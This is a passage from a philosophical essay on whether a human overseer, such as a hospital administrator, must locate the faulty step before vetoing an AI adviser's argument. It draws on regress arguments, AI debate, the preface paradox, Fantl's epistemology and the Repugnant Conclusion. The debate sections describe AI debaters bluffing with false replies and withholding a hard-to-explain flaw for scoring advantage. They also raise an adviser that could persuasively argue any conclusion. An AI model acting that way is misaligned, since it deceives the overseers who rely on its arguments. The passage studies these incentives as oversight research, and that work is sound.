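Once the administrator names claim 3, the adviser can ask what is wrong with the argument for claim 3. If she names a part of that argument, the adviser can ask what is wrong with the argument for that part, and so on. This downward regress has to end if two conditions hold, although it looks like the tortoise's.

Suppose the adviser must hand over its whole argument before the demands start, and the argument isn't circular. If the administrator rejects the conclusion, she has to name either a premise that directly supports it or the inference from those premises. If she names the inference, the search ends at that step. If she names a premise, the next demand concerns only the part of the argument that supports that premise, which has fewer steps than the whole. The number of steps in dispute falls with each demand, so an argument of 1,000 steps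 can produce at most 1,000 demands. It will usually produce far fewer. For example, if every claim above the lowest layer rests on ten others, three demands take her from the conclusion to one of 1,000 claims at the bottom.

Achilles' reply about Zeno, that the distances kept shrinking, fits the search for a faulty step better than it fits his own dispute with the tortoise, where the argument grows from two premises to three to four. Shrinking alone would not guarantee an end, since someone can halve a distance forever, but repeatedly halving a list of steps eventually leaves a single step.

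The overseer must also be able to judge the smallest parts directly. If she can't tell whether a basic premise is true, the demands for reasons end without her reaching a verdict. When an argument claims to be a strict proof and its conclusion is false, either the inference is bad or some premise is false, and the same holds for whatever supports that premise. An overseer who could recognise every false claim would be able to trace the fault to its source, but one with only a hunch may follow the wrong premise and blame a sound step.

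Requiring the argument to be fixed in advance can exclude useful evidence. If the administrator says that monitors don't detect confusion, and the adviser has good data showing that these ones do, a sensible hospital would want to know. But if the adviser may add new support, the number of steps in dispute can rise as well as fall, and the proof that the questions end no longer works.

### When objections have objections

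Abram Demski examines this kind of open-ended exchange for AI debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that whenever an option is terrible by human values, some explanation would show a human why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He also assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including every bad objection and every bad reply to an objection.

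If Armstrong is right, every justified veto of a terrible option rests on a reason that somebody could state. Demski says Armstrong's hypothesis isn't clearly true or false, though he finds it natural to think that people could understand a violation of their own values. Even if the hypothesis is true, the overseer may not be able to find the explanation herself, so he has two AI debaters look for it.

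In his game, a human judges each new argument as if nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points. In his example, a person has found $100, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. After the first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, the second concedes.

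The 2-point penalty is meant to make conceding attractive. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and an honest opponent refutes every false reply it can answer. If the penalty were only 1 point, a false reply would gain 1 point and lose 0.9 on average, so a beaten debater would keep bluffing. With a 2-point penalty, the average loss is 1.8, so the debater does better to concede.

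This works only if the honest side's answers can withstand dishonest replies. Demski had assumed that every bad argument has a good answer, but he hadn't ruled out convincing bad answers to good arguments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that if a debater can always find a convincing reply to any argument, honest or not, the exchange never ends and the judge can't tell which side is honest. He thought the proposal had to assume that convincing dishonest replies can't always be found. Demski added a note to the post accepting the problem and conceding that he had little argument left for his scoring. He preferred a weaker assumption, such as that dishonest replies are harder to find during training. They disagreed about how strong an assumption was needed, and neither showed that objections to objections come to an end.

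Demski's post also quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik, who has a similar view of debate but wants it to be zero-sum. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. Penalties for long or inconclusive exchanges can stop a regress, but they most discourage sound objections that are hard to explain.

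### Rules for overruling rules

Under the meta-level version of the locating rule, the administrator proposes keeping existing practice until a trial on one ward has gone well. The following month, the adviser recommends withdrawing a drip pump that has twice delivered ten times the right dose. Her rule would keep the pump in use until the trial is over, and she rejects that. Asked for a rule that covers the exception, she says that existing practice should give way when waiting would itself endanger patients. The adviser points out that waking patients slows their recovery, so waiting endangers them too, and her new rule would also mean ending the 2 a.m. round. She rejects that as well, and needs a third rule for when the second gives way.

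A rule for overruling another rule isn't part of that rule, so nothing gets smaller as this regress moves upward. There is no highest level at which the questions would have to stop.

Philosophers know the problem from the study of moral uncertainty. Someone who can't decide between Kantian and utilitarian ethics could follow whichever theory seems more probable, or choose the option that scores best on average across the theories. But they may also be unsure which of those methods to use, and how to choose between methods. Andrew Sepielli suspects that most people are uncertain at every level, since hardly anyone has firm views about the thousandth. Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, turns this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

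1. An act is rationally permissible only if some true norm that applies to the agent permits it.
2. Suppose that norms apply only to people who accept them. Then a norm that the agent doubts can't permit an act unless a higher norm permits it in light of that doubt.
3. At every level, a reasonable agent has some doubt about whether the act is permissible.
4. So, on that supposition, no act is ever rationally permissible.

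Tarsney considers this conclusion absurd, so he rejects the supposition and concludes that at least one norm must bind people whether or not they believe it. He states the argument for agents with unlimited computing power, so the regress does not result from a lack of time.

Philosophers disagree about which norm should end the demand for reasons. Brian Weatherson thinks that ordinary moral norms bind people whatever they believe, so higher-order rules are unnecessary. Tarsney wants to exempt only the enkratic principle from doubt, which says roughly that a rational person acts in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. Sepielli distinguishes the mild doubt people have about anything they wouldn't bet their life on from the conscious feeling of not knowing what to do. He has only the mild doubt about the strings of a guitar, so he can simply play a chord, but on a banjo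 he has to work it out. Perhaps people may likewise act on a norm when they have only mild doubt about it.

Sepielli admits that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show that they were right to. He thinks a leap of faith is less reckless at a higher level than at a lower one, but it is still a leap. One drawback of his suggestion for oversight is that an overconfident administrator would feel settled almost at once.

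A hospital that adopts Weatherson's or Tarsney's kind of answer would hold her to one rule even when she no longer believes in it. The law does the same when it fixes in advance whose verdict wins. Agreeing to stop there ends the regress but doesn't make the rule correct. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds a parallel regress for people who design AI systems, argues that the existing answers stop it at a point that is either too arbitrary or too hard to put into practice, and proposes a new strategy.

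### Doubts that shrink at every level

It would be better if the higher levels eventually agreed, because then she could stop without choosing among them. According to Tarsney, the most promising argument that they do is Trammell's proof that agreement is guaranteed under certain conditions.

Suppose the administrator rates ending the round on a scale from 0 to 100. It scores 80 when she goes by the steps and 20 when she goes by her judgment of the whole. She thinks each score is equally likely to be right, and she can't decide between two rules for combining them. The even rule takes the average, while the cautious rule gives a quarter of the weight to the higher score and three quarters to the lower. The two rules give different answers, so she applies both rules again to those answers, and so on.

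| Level | Even rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 38.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 40.63 | 39.69 | 0.94 |

The gap shrinks by three quarters each time, and both scores approach 40, the fixed point. If keeping the round scores 45, the rules give different answers at level 1, but from level 2 onwards both imply that the hospital should keep it. She can stop there without knowing which rule is correct. If keeping the round scores exactly 40, ending it always scores slightly higher under the even rule and slightly lower under the cautious rule, so no finite number of levels resolves the difference.

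Trammell's conditions are that she takes only finitely many rules seriously at each level, that every rule gives a numerical score in every case, and that every rule compromises, meaning its score falls strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below whenever those differ. Even then, the guarantee may apply only after she has gone past all the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For it to apply within those levels, as in the table, she must also use the same rules at every level, and small changes in the scores the rules start from must make only small changes in the scores they give.

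One uncompromising rule can spoil this. If the cautious rule is replaced with a pessimistic one that always takes the lowest score, the even rule gives 50, then 35, then 27.5, and keeps falling toward 20, so the pessimistic rule alone determines the result. Giving the pessimistic rule a probability of 1% only slows the fall. If she also takes seriously a rule that always picks the highest score, the scores from these two rules stay at 80 and 20 forever.

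Tarsney points out that several well-known proposals break the conditions. Following the theory that seems most probable isn't a compromise, and many moral theories don't produce numerical scores. The rules an overseer is likely to propose break the conditions in the same ways. "Always trust the steps" and "always trust my overall impression" each use only one score, and "keep existing practice until a trial succeeds" doesn't give a score.

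Sepielli hopes, more modestly, that the list of options that might be permissible can only get shorter at higher levels. Tarsney replies that this could be true and still not help. Someone who gives a little credence to every rule will never remove an option from the list, and even if the list stops changing, that doesn't show that any option on it is permissible.

### Where each version comes to rest

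Under the strict version of the locating rule, if the adviser fixes its argument in advance and a doubtful inference counts as a named step, the exchange ends at a single premise or inference that the administrator rejects without further argument. If the adviser can keep adding support, the exchange continues until the adviser has nothing convincing left to say or someone imposes a limit. If the procedure answers every doubt about an inference with another premise to approve, it reproduces Carroll's regress even if the administrator agrees to everything. Mackenzie's ban would stop that regress, but it gives the last word to the proponent, whereas the strict version gives it to the critic.

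Putting the conclusion on hold while others search for the fault changes who searches, but not the conditions that decide whether the search ends. The meta-level version regresses whenever the administrator may reject her rule's result and must then offer a higher rule. The regress stops if the first rule binds her, or in the narrow range of cases where the rules she takes seriously converge.

So a working procedure accepts someone's unexplained judgment at some point. Suppose a hospital accepts her unexplained rejection of claim 3 but not her unexplained rejection of the whole policy. It can't defend the difference by saying that only the first comes with reasons, since neither does. It needs evidence that people judge single steps more reliably than whole arguments. In Ought's film-review experiment, people who judged single steps let false arguments through.

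## The preface paradox: knowing there is an error without knowing where

Even if people judge single steps very reliably, an overseer can approve every step for good reasons and still have good reason to think that the argument contains a mistake. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a book's author in this position.

### An author who expects mistakes

Authors often thank their colleagues in the preface and take responsibility for any errors that remain. Some say that there are errors. Makinson quotes R. L. Wilder, who thanks colleagues and students in his 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics and adds that the errors "to be found herein are not their fault". Taking the blame is usually a ritual, but Makinson thinks admitting to errors is often sincere.

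An author may believe every statement in their new book. They believed every statement in their earlier books too, and readers found mistakes in those. So the author reasonably believes that the new book also contains a false statement. These beliefs can't all be true, and the author knows it, but dropping the belief about mistakes would mean ignoring experience. Makinson similarly says that a philosopher is sensible to expect some of their current views to turn out wrong, and rash to claim to be right about everything.

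His tentative answer is that each belief can be rational without the whole set being rational. The example shows only that each belief, including the one in the preface, is rational. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author must change something to have a rational set of beliefs. The paper doesn't say what to change, and the author may have no more reason to delete one sentence than another. Under the locating rule, an overseer in the author's position would have to pick a sentence anyway.

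### Fifty steps at 98% each

The contradiction disappears if people report how confident they are in each claim instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, counting the last inference, each step is 98% likely to be right, and errors are independent. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 64%. An overseer can therefore be very sure of each step and still doubt the whole argument without contradiction.

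Now suppose she learns for certain that some step is wrong. Whenever step 17 is wrong, some step is wrong, so she can update the chance that step 17 is wrong by dividing its earlier value, 2%, by the earlier chance that some step was wrong, 64%. The result is about 3%. Every step is still about 97% likely to be right, so if she names one, she will almost always accuse a sound step. She would have to list 19 steps to have an even chance of including a faulty one. If someone asks her which step is wrong, the honest answer is that there is no particular step she believes is wrong. Honest debaters in AI debate can have the same problem with an opponent's long argument.

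A procedure that records only yes or no makes this worse. In the dialogue game DC, the adviser could ask her to affirm steps 1 and 2 together, then steps 1 to 3, and so on. Joining two accepted claims with "and" is about as basic as an inference can be, so Mackenzie's ban would prevent her from challenging it. Each addition lowers her confidence in the combined claim by less than two percentage points. But by the 35th step she is affirming something she thinks is more likely false than true, and by the 50th her confidence has fallen to 36%. If she stops at any point, she has to withdraw something she has good reason to keep. Recording her confidence in each step would avoid this.

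The 64% is the chance of a mistake somewhere, not the chance that the conclusion is false. A book with a wrong date in chapter 3 may still be right about who started the war.

### How much doubt one step must carry

An overseer of a short argument has less of an excuse. Let *n* be the number of steps, and let *c* be her confidence that at least one of them is wrong. Her doubt about a step is the probability she gives to that step being wrong. The following reasoning shows how large at least one of these doubts must be:

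1. Add up her doubts about all *n* steps. The total counts every possible mistake at least once, and counts cases with several mistakes more than once.
2. So *c* can't be larger than this total.
3. If every doubt were smaller than *c*/*n*, the total would be smaller than *c*.
4. So she must have a doubt of at least *c*/*n* about at least one step.

If an overseer is 90% sure that a three-step argument contains a mistake, she must give at least one step at least a 30% chance of being wrong, so she can't be 98% sure of each step. With 50 steps, that minimum falls to 1.8%, and she probably has that much doubt about most things she believes.

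The hospital's argument had five steps, so an administrator who is 90% sure that it contains a mistake must have at least 18% doubt about at least one of them. She can still agree with every step, if agreeing means thinking it more likely true than not. But it is fair to ask which step she is least sure of, and she should usually be able to answer.

Even someone with a large doubt can't always identify the fault. Mary knew that Bob could afford only one of two trips, so she was certain that one of John's two claims was false. She therefore had to doubt at least one of them by 50% or more. If she considered the trips equally likely, she doubted each claim by exactly 50% and still couldn't say which was false.

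The minimum of *c*/*n* holds whether or not the errors are independent, but her actual doubts may have to be much larger. The table shows how much she must doubt each step if she is 90% sure there is a mistake and doubts all the steps equally.

| How the errors are related | 3 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At most one step can be wrong | 30% | 1.8% |
| Errors are independent | 54% | 4.5% |
| Either every step is wrong or none is | 90% | 90% |

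The bottom row could describe an argument in which every step depends on one shared assumption. An overseer who is 90% sure that such an argument is flawed should be able to name the assumption, so the locating rule is easy for her to satisfy. The rule is hardest to satisfy when an argument has many steps that can fail separately.

Dependence between steps also changes how likely an argument is to contain a mistake. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake can range from 2%, when the errors always occur together, to 100%, when every argument has exactly one wrong step. So a hospital that has measured how reliable single steps are still doesn't know how reliable the whole argument is.

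A shared assumption is more dangerous for the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because those papers are backups for one another. Even if one sound paper would be enough, a shared error invalidates all ten at once. A chain of 50 steps has no backups, and one mistake breaks it, so 50 separate chances of a mistake are worse than a single shared one.

### When a veto is evidence

None of these figures depends on how the overseer reacts to the argument as a whole. To see what her veto adds, suppose she vetoes 80% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments like the one with 50 independent steps, about 636 are flawed and 364 are sound. She vetoes about 509 of the flawed ones and 73 of the sound ones. So when she vetoes an argument, the chance that it is flawed rises from about 64% to about 87%. When she lets one through, the chance falls to about 30%.

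Her veto is evidence of a flaw because she is four times as likely to veto a flawed argument as a sound one. A colleague who vetoes 20% of flawed arguments and 5% of sound ones has the same ratio, so each of the colleague's vetoes is just as informative, although the colleague misses far more mistakes. A veto from someone who vetoes 80% of flawed and sound arguments alike provides no information.

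How much a veto should count also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If only 5% of its arguments contain a flaw, a veto from the first overseer raises the chance of a flaw to just 17%. A hospital that always obeyed her would then block nearly five sound arguments for each flawed one. In that case, a veto might justify a second look, but not much more.

Her veto also gives almost no information about where the mistake is. If she reacts only to whether the argument is flawed, not to which step is wrong, each of the 50 steps is still about 97% likely to be right after a veto. The veto raises the chance of a mistake somewhere by 23 percentage points, but the chance of a mistake in any given step by less than one. Under the strict version of the locating rule, the hospital would discard this evidence because she can't use it to name a faulty step.

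The rates of 80% and 20% are only illustrative, but experiments have measured how well people find errors. A hospital could estimate its own administrator's rates without asking her to explain a veto, by occasionally showing her arguments with known flaws and seeing which ones she rejects.

### Knowing that an argument is misleading

An 87% chance of a flaw is still well short of knowledge. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl makes the bolder claim that people can know an argument's conclusion is false without being able to say what is wrong with the argument. Some of his cases are uncontroversial. Most people who can't answer Zeno's paradoxes still know that things move, and someone fooled by a trick proof that 1 equals 0 doesn't start to doubt arithmetic.

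Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person who has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about the fault. Exposing a flaw means explaining why the argument fails, as someone does by noticing that the trick proof divides by zero. Knowing that the conclusion is false isn't enough. Between these cases, a person can be more or less sure that they have found the fault, and can have narrowed it down more or less. An administrator who suspects that "something about confused patients" is wrong has partly located the fault, and a rule that requires locating it would have to specify whether that is enough.

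One of Fantl's examples is a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, but still knows who did it. Other people might reasonably find the fingerprints convincing, because they don't share the murderer's memory of the crime. The administrator's twenty years of night shifts could give her a similar advantage over colleagues who have only the five lines.

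Fantl wants to extend this from trick proofs to controversial matters such as whether vaccines cause autism. Clever people have a motive to build convincing arguments on both sides of any controversy, and a layperson can't assess many of the methods they use. The layperson should therefore expect some arguments for false conclusions to look flawless, so finding a flawless-looking argument is only weak evidence for its conclusion. Similarly, one coin toss that lands heads hardly suggests a weighted coin, though a thousand heads in a row would.

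In the language of probability, let M mean that the argument is misleading, in the sense that its conclusion is false, and let AF mean that it appears flawless. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF)

The left side is how sure someone should be that the argument is misleading after failing to find a flaw. If misleading arguments look flawless to this person about as often as arguments in general do, P(AF | M) and P(AF) cancel out, and failing to find a flaw shouldn't change how sure they are.

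For example, suppose a statistician and a nurse are each 95% sure that an argument's conclusion is false. Each would find 90% of sound arguments flawless, but the statistician would be fooled by 10% of misleading ones and the nurse by 80%. If neither can find a flaw, the statistician's confidence should drop from 95% to 68%, but the nurse's only to 94%. Fantl accepts that amateurs can sometimes keep knowledge that experts would lose, though amateurs may find it harder to acquire.

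This works only if the amateur's belief rests on evidence that they can evaluate. Someone who can't assess a contrarian's climate data may still be able to recognise that climate scientists agree. In the hospital, the administrator's failure to find a fault in a complicated staffing model is only weak evidence that the model is right, but her failure to find one in a claim about how patients behave at 3 a.m. is much stronger evidence for that claim. A locating rule that treats both failures alike gives at least one of them the wrong weight.

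Fantl also discusses a case that seems to count against him. A surgeon tells a patient that a bone in their wrist is fractured. Later, in a company doctor's office, the patient sees their X-ray with a note saying that no fracture is visible, and they can't see one either. Fantl agrees that the patient can't ignore the X-ray, even though they know nothing about reading X-rays, because an X-ray like that would be surprising if the bone were broken. But if the patient had been certain that the company doctor would produce something convincing whether or not the bone was broken, the X-ray should not have changed their mind. An overseer who believes that an AI adviser could argue persuasively for any conclusion is in the same position as a patient with that certainty.

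The same reasoning reduces the value of naming a fault. Fantl notes that people tend to protect what they already believe, so they find flaws in sound arguments as well as misleading ones. Suppose an overseer names a fault in 90% of flawed arguments and 75% of sound ones. When she names one, the chance that the 50-step argument is flawed rises only from 64% to 68%, compared with 87% for the bare veto described above. A named fault has the advantage that other people can check it, but until someone does, it may deserve less weight than an unexplained veto from someone who is better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones.

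### Running the argument backwards

G. E. Moore had defended a similar response to scepticism. Faced with an argument that nobody knows there is an external world, he held that he was more certain that he had a hand than of the sceptic's premises. He could therefore infer that, because the conclusion was false, something in the argument must be wrong. According to Fantl, he still tried to name the fault. He was inclined to reject the premise in Bertrand Russell's version that inductive and analogical arguments never give certain knowledge.

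Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, defended this kind of response in 2005. In a passage that Fantl quotes, Kelly says a person may fail to find a flaw in an argument either because the argument is sound or because they have missed something. If their own limitations are the better explanation, they should not change their mind. Kelly considers this an unusually modest form of dogmatism because the person keeps their belief by distrusting their own ability to find mistakes.

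Kelly also thinks that when a judgment about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, people should give up the principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against this, and against Moore's idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, approaches the dispute through Roderick Chisholm's problem of the criterion, which concerns whether to start from particular things people know or from a general test for knowledge. Pickavance thinks the problem has only two solutions, one of them a form of scepticism, and that Kelly's criticism of sceptics fails.

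The length of an argument matters more to an overseer than this debate suggests. Moore compared his certainty about his hand with his certainty about the sceptic's premises, which makes sense when there are few premises. But the conclusion of a valid argument only has to be as likely as all the premises being true together. With 50 independent premises at 98% each, that is 36%, so an overseer could be up to 64% sure that the conclusion is false while doubting each premise by only 2%. Rejecting a long argument therefore takes far less certainty than Moore had about his hand.

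### Amateurs, dogmatists and the people who must decide

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne worries about evidence that people know exists but haven't read. In one of his examples, which Fantl discusses, someone who studied an economic question carefully fifteen years ago searches for recent work and gets thousands of results. Their old reasons still seem right to them, but some of the new work challenges their thinking. Ballantyne concludes that their belief is usually no longer rational. Fantl is more optimistic, and points out that people can know the Holocaust happened without reading the large literature that denies it.

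Ballantyne also objects to the advantage that Fantl gives amateurs. An amateur can reflect that an expert who found no flaw would have to become less confident, and that the amateur escapes this only by never having done the work. That seems a poor reason to stay confident. Ballantyne adds that an amateur's sense that something is obvious is unreliable, because it wasn't trained on a representative sample of the evidence.

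Fantl answers that the amateur could instead presume that an expert would find the fault. Which of these thoughts is right depends on whether the amateur knows that the conclusion is false. If they learn that experts have also failed to find a flaw, that new evidence may cost them their knowledge. This seems reasonable, but it makes the amateur's position depend heavily on what experts have said. In a hospital, it would mean asking other night nurses and a statistician to read the argument before giving much weight, either way, to the administrator's failure to find a fault. Ballantyne's point about training is less of a problem for the night nurse, because her twenty years of nights are a large sample, at least of the patients on her ward.

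McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees with Fantl that people can know something even when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, but disagrees about whether they should discuss the argument. Fantl thinks that people who know an argument is misleading should often refuse to discuss it. If they admit that nothing will change their mind, the discussion rarely persuades anyone, and if they hide this, they are being deceptive. McCormick thinks that a closed-minded discussion can be both honest and useful. If a friend started to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory, she would ask how they came to believe it, without pretending that they might convince her. Fantl agrees that this can work but thinks it takes unusual charm, since the friend wants someone to engage with the evidence point by point.

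McCormick's position is more useful for oversight. If the hospital suspends a policy and searches for the fault, it needs the administrator's help even if no result will change her mind. She can go through the alarm records and describe particular nights, and her colleagues can draw their own conclusions. She should tell them that her mind is made up, so that they don't mistake her continued opposition for a result of the search.

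The most obvious worry about Fantl's view is that it gives dogmatists an excuse. Kripke raised a similar paradox. Someone who knows that Tom stole a book also knows that any evidence of Tom's innocence is misleading, so it seems they may ignore all of it in advance. The usual answer, from Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge, and the person then loses the permission to ignore evidence. Fantl accepts this for surprising evidence, but thinks knowledge can often survive arguments the person expected.

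A conspiracy theorist will claim to have expected them too. Fantl replies that his principle covers only people who really do know, and that people can misapply any true principle. It is safe to pull the trigger of an empty gun, even though people sometimes wrongly think a gun is empty. This defends the principle, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether they really know something in a particular case.

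Fantl runs into the same difficulty when he considers dismissing arguments that resemble ones that have misled people before. He would like to reject new arguments for racist conclusions because earlier ones were wrong. But he notices that opponents of abortion reason the same way when they compare arguments about whether a foetus is human to old defences of slavery. An overseer whose meta-level rule was "reject arguments of a kind that has fooled us before" would have to say which past arguments count as the same kind.

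Even if the administrator knows that the policy is wrong, that doesn't settle what her colleagues should do. In the murder case, the murderer knows who did it, but a jury that has only the fingerprints may still be right to acquit. Likewise, the administrator may be entitled to go on believing that the hospital should keep the 2 a.m. round without her colleagues being obliged to keep it. They would do better to ask how often the arguments she vetoed in the past turned out to be flawed, compared with the ones she let through.

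## The Repugnant Conclusion: wide rejection and no agreed fault

The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, one of the best known in ethics, has only three premises. Most philosophers who discuss it reject the conclusion, but after four decades they still disagree about which premise is false. The fault ought to be easier to find here than in an argument with 50 steps, where a mistake could be almost anywhere.

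Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, set out what he called the Repugnant Conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. According to it, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members had lives barely worth living. Parfit once suggested that the only good things in such lives might be muzak and potatoes. The larger population can still contain more happiness in total. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares it to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each.

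### The argument in three worlds

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives a short version of the argument that assigns each life a welfare level. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than nothing.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
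| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The premises are:

1. A+ is better than A. Everyone in A gains a point, and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+. The same people exist, their total welfare is higher, and they share it equally.
3. "Better than" is transitive: if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

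So Z is better than A. With enough people, the same reasoning works for any happy population and for lives as close to 0 as anyone likes.

Parfit's original argument used "mere addition", which leaves the first million at exactly 100 and adds the others. He thought the larger world might then be neither better nor worse than A, nor exactly as good. Huemer's version avoids this reply by making the first million slightly happier.

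Each premise is hard to give up. Everyone who would exist in A or A+ has a selfish reason to prefer A+, including the people at level 1, who would otherwise not exist. In the move to Z, a million people lose 98 points each and 99 million people gain 2 each, so the total gain is about twice the total loss. Someone who denied transitivity might prefer A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z. They would then pay a little for each swap and end up where they started with less money.

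### Blaming different premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with the problem, several of which deny the first premise. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson hold that a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level, and makes the world worse if it is below. If that level is 10, each life counts for its welfare minus 10. World A then scores 90 million, while A+ scores minus 800 million because of the people at level 1. A drawback of this view is that it also ranks 16 million lives at level 3 as worse than a million lives of torment at minus 100. According to Huemer, the three economists accept this kind of result.

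Ranking worlds by average welfare also denies the first premise, because the average falls from 100 to 2 in A+. But suppose we could add to world A either one person at minus 10 or 1,000 people at 50. The miserable person would lower the average by about 0.0001 and the 1,000 happy people by about 0.05, so adding the miserable person would be better on the average view.

Variable-value views try to improve on this by letting each extra life add less as the population grows. Stefánsson (2021) found that, under plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well, these views lead to conclusions that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of Parfit's conclusion. Rozas (2024), in *Cómo no evitar la conclusión muy repugnante*, argues that some critical-level views also fail to avoid an even worse conclusion, in which the larger population includes many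 people whose lives are full of suffering.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny transitivity instead. They think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as, say, fifty years of ecstasy, but also that a slightly weaker pleasure is better if it lasts much longer. A series of such improvements can lead from ecstasy to a very long, mild pleasure that is worse than the original ecstasy. Huemer replies that people can't grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last. The ecstasy no longer seems better when one second of it is compared with a thousand years of mild pleasure.

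Jan Narveson's view also conflicts with transitivity, for a different reason. He holds that a world can be better only if it is better for someone. Z is worse than A for the original million, and not better for the other 99 million, who have no welfare in A. So on his view A is better than Z, even though A+ is better than A and Z is better than A+. Huemer objects that this view would count creating ten billion people in constant agony as an improvement if it made everyone already alive slightly happier.

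### How Parfit chose a premise

Parfit accepts the first premise and transitivity, so he has to reject the second premise. He thinks a world like Z would lose the best things in life, such as art, science, deep love and friendship, and that this loss can outweigh a larger total of wellbeing shared more equally.

This works less well when the losses are small. In another version of the argument, the first world has some number of people at 100. The second has the same number at 101 and a million times as many others at 95. The third has the same population as the second, with everyone at 99. The best-off lose only two points, so it is hard to deny that the third world is better than the second. If it is, similar steps lead from 99 to 98, and eventually down to lives barely worth living.

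Parfit answers that the second and third worlds are "imprecisely equally good". In his example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. The slightly more successful writer still has a better life than the fairly successful one. So each world in a series can be no worse than the one before, and the last can still be worse than the first, because "not worse than" isn't transitive, even though "better than" is.

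He admits that this isn't plausible in itself as a claim about the second and third worlds. But he thinks an argument fails if denying one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. This test doesn't require him to find anything wrong with the premise apart from the conclusion it leads to. It picks out the premise he can most easily give up, much as Cramer and Friese's system rejects the least trusted claim. Someone who cares less about art and more about equality would give up a different premise.

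### Accepting the conclusion, and what 29 researchers agreed

Huemer accepts the conclusion and tries to explain why people find it repugnant. They may imagine living in each world themselves, and anyone would prefer to live in A. People imagine a million and a billion in much the same way, so they fail to appreciate how many people live in Z. They are also bad at multiplying small amounts. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after fifty folds, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. They may also picture a life barely worth living as slightly bad.

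Torbjörn Tännsjö, who also accepts the conclusion, has suggested that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives barely worth living. If so, Z would be much less bleak than it sounds.

Parfit thinks the point about large numbers misses what people believe, because they don't need to imagine a billion lives to understand the claim that no number of drab lives would be better than many excellent ones. This is a fair reply to the charge that people don't understand the question, but it doesn't show that their answer is reliable.

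In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Tännsjö, published a joint statement. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agree on three points:

- A theory of population ethics isn't inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
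- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

They take no position on whether the conclusion is true, or on whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour. Their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, some think the arguments for it are strong, and some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. Others point out that theories that disagree about the conclusion may agree about every choice people will ever face.

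The statement limits a holistic veto but doesn't require anyone to name a faulty premise. A theorist may still count the conclusion's repugnance against a theory, but that alone can't settle the matter. Zuber and colleagues also quote a 2017 paper in which Parfit said, "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". Parfit still thought the conclusion was false. Together with his 2016 test, this means that a critic has to give up some premise, but may choose it partly because the conclusion is so hard to believe.

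### Should someone who rejects Z have to choose?

The *c*/*n* bound implies that anyone who is 90% sure that Z isn't better than A must have at least 30% doubt about one of the three premises, so it is fair to ask which one they doubt most. But if they doubt all three equally, they can't honestly pick one, just as Mary couldn't choose between Bob's two trips.

The best argument for making people name a faulty premise is that a bare rejection seems to let them avoid hard questions. People who deny the first premise have to explain why they would add a miserable person instead of 1,000 happy ones, or why slightly good lives can be worse than torment. People who deny transitivity have to explain why nobody can exploit their preferences to take all their money. A person who only says that Z is worse doesn't have to answer any of these questions, although at least one premise must be false if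 they are right.

Naming a premise to reject is also less useful here than in the hospital, where colleagues can check a complaint about the alarms against records. No records show whether an extra life at level 1 makes the world better. Critics can test their choice of premise only by seeing what follows from it in other cases, and specialists have found serious problems with every option. If a rule forced each critic to name a premise, the answers would mostly show which of these problems bothers each critic least.

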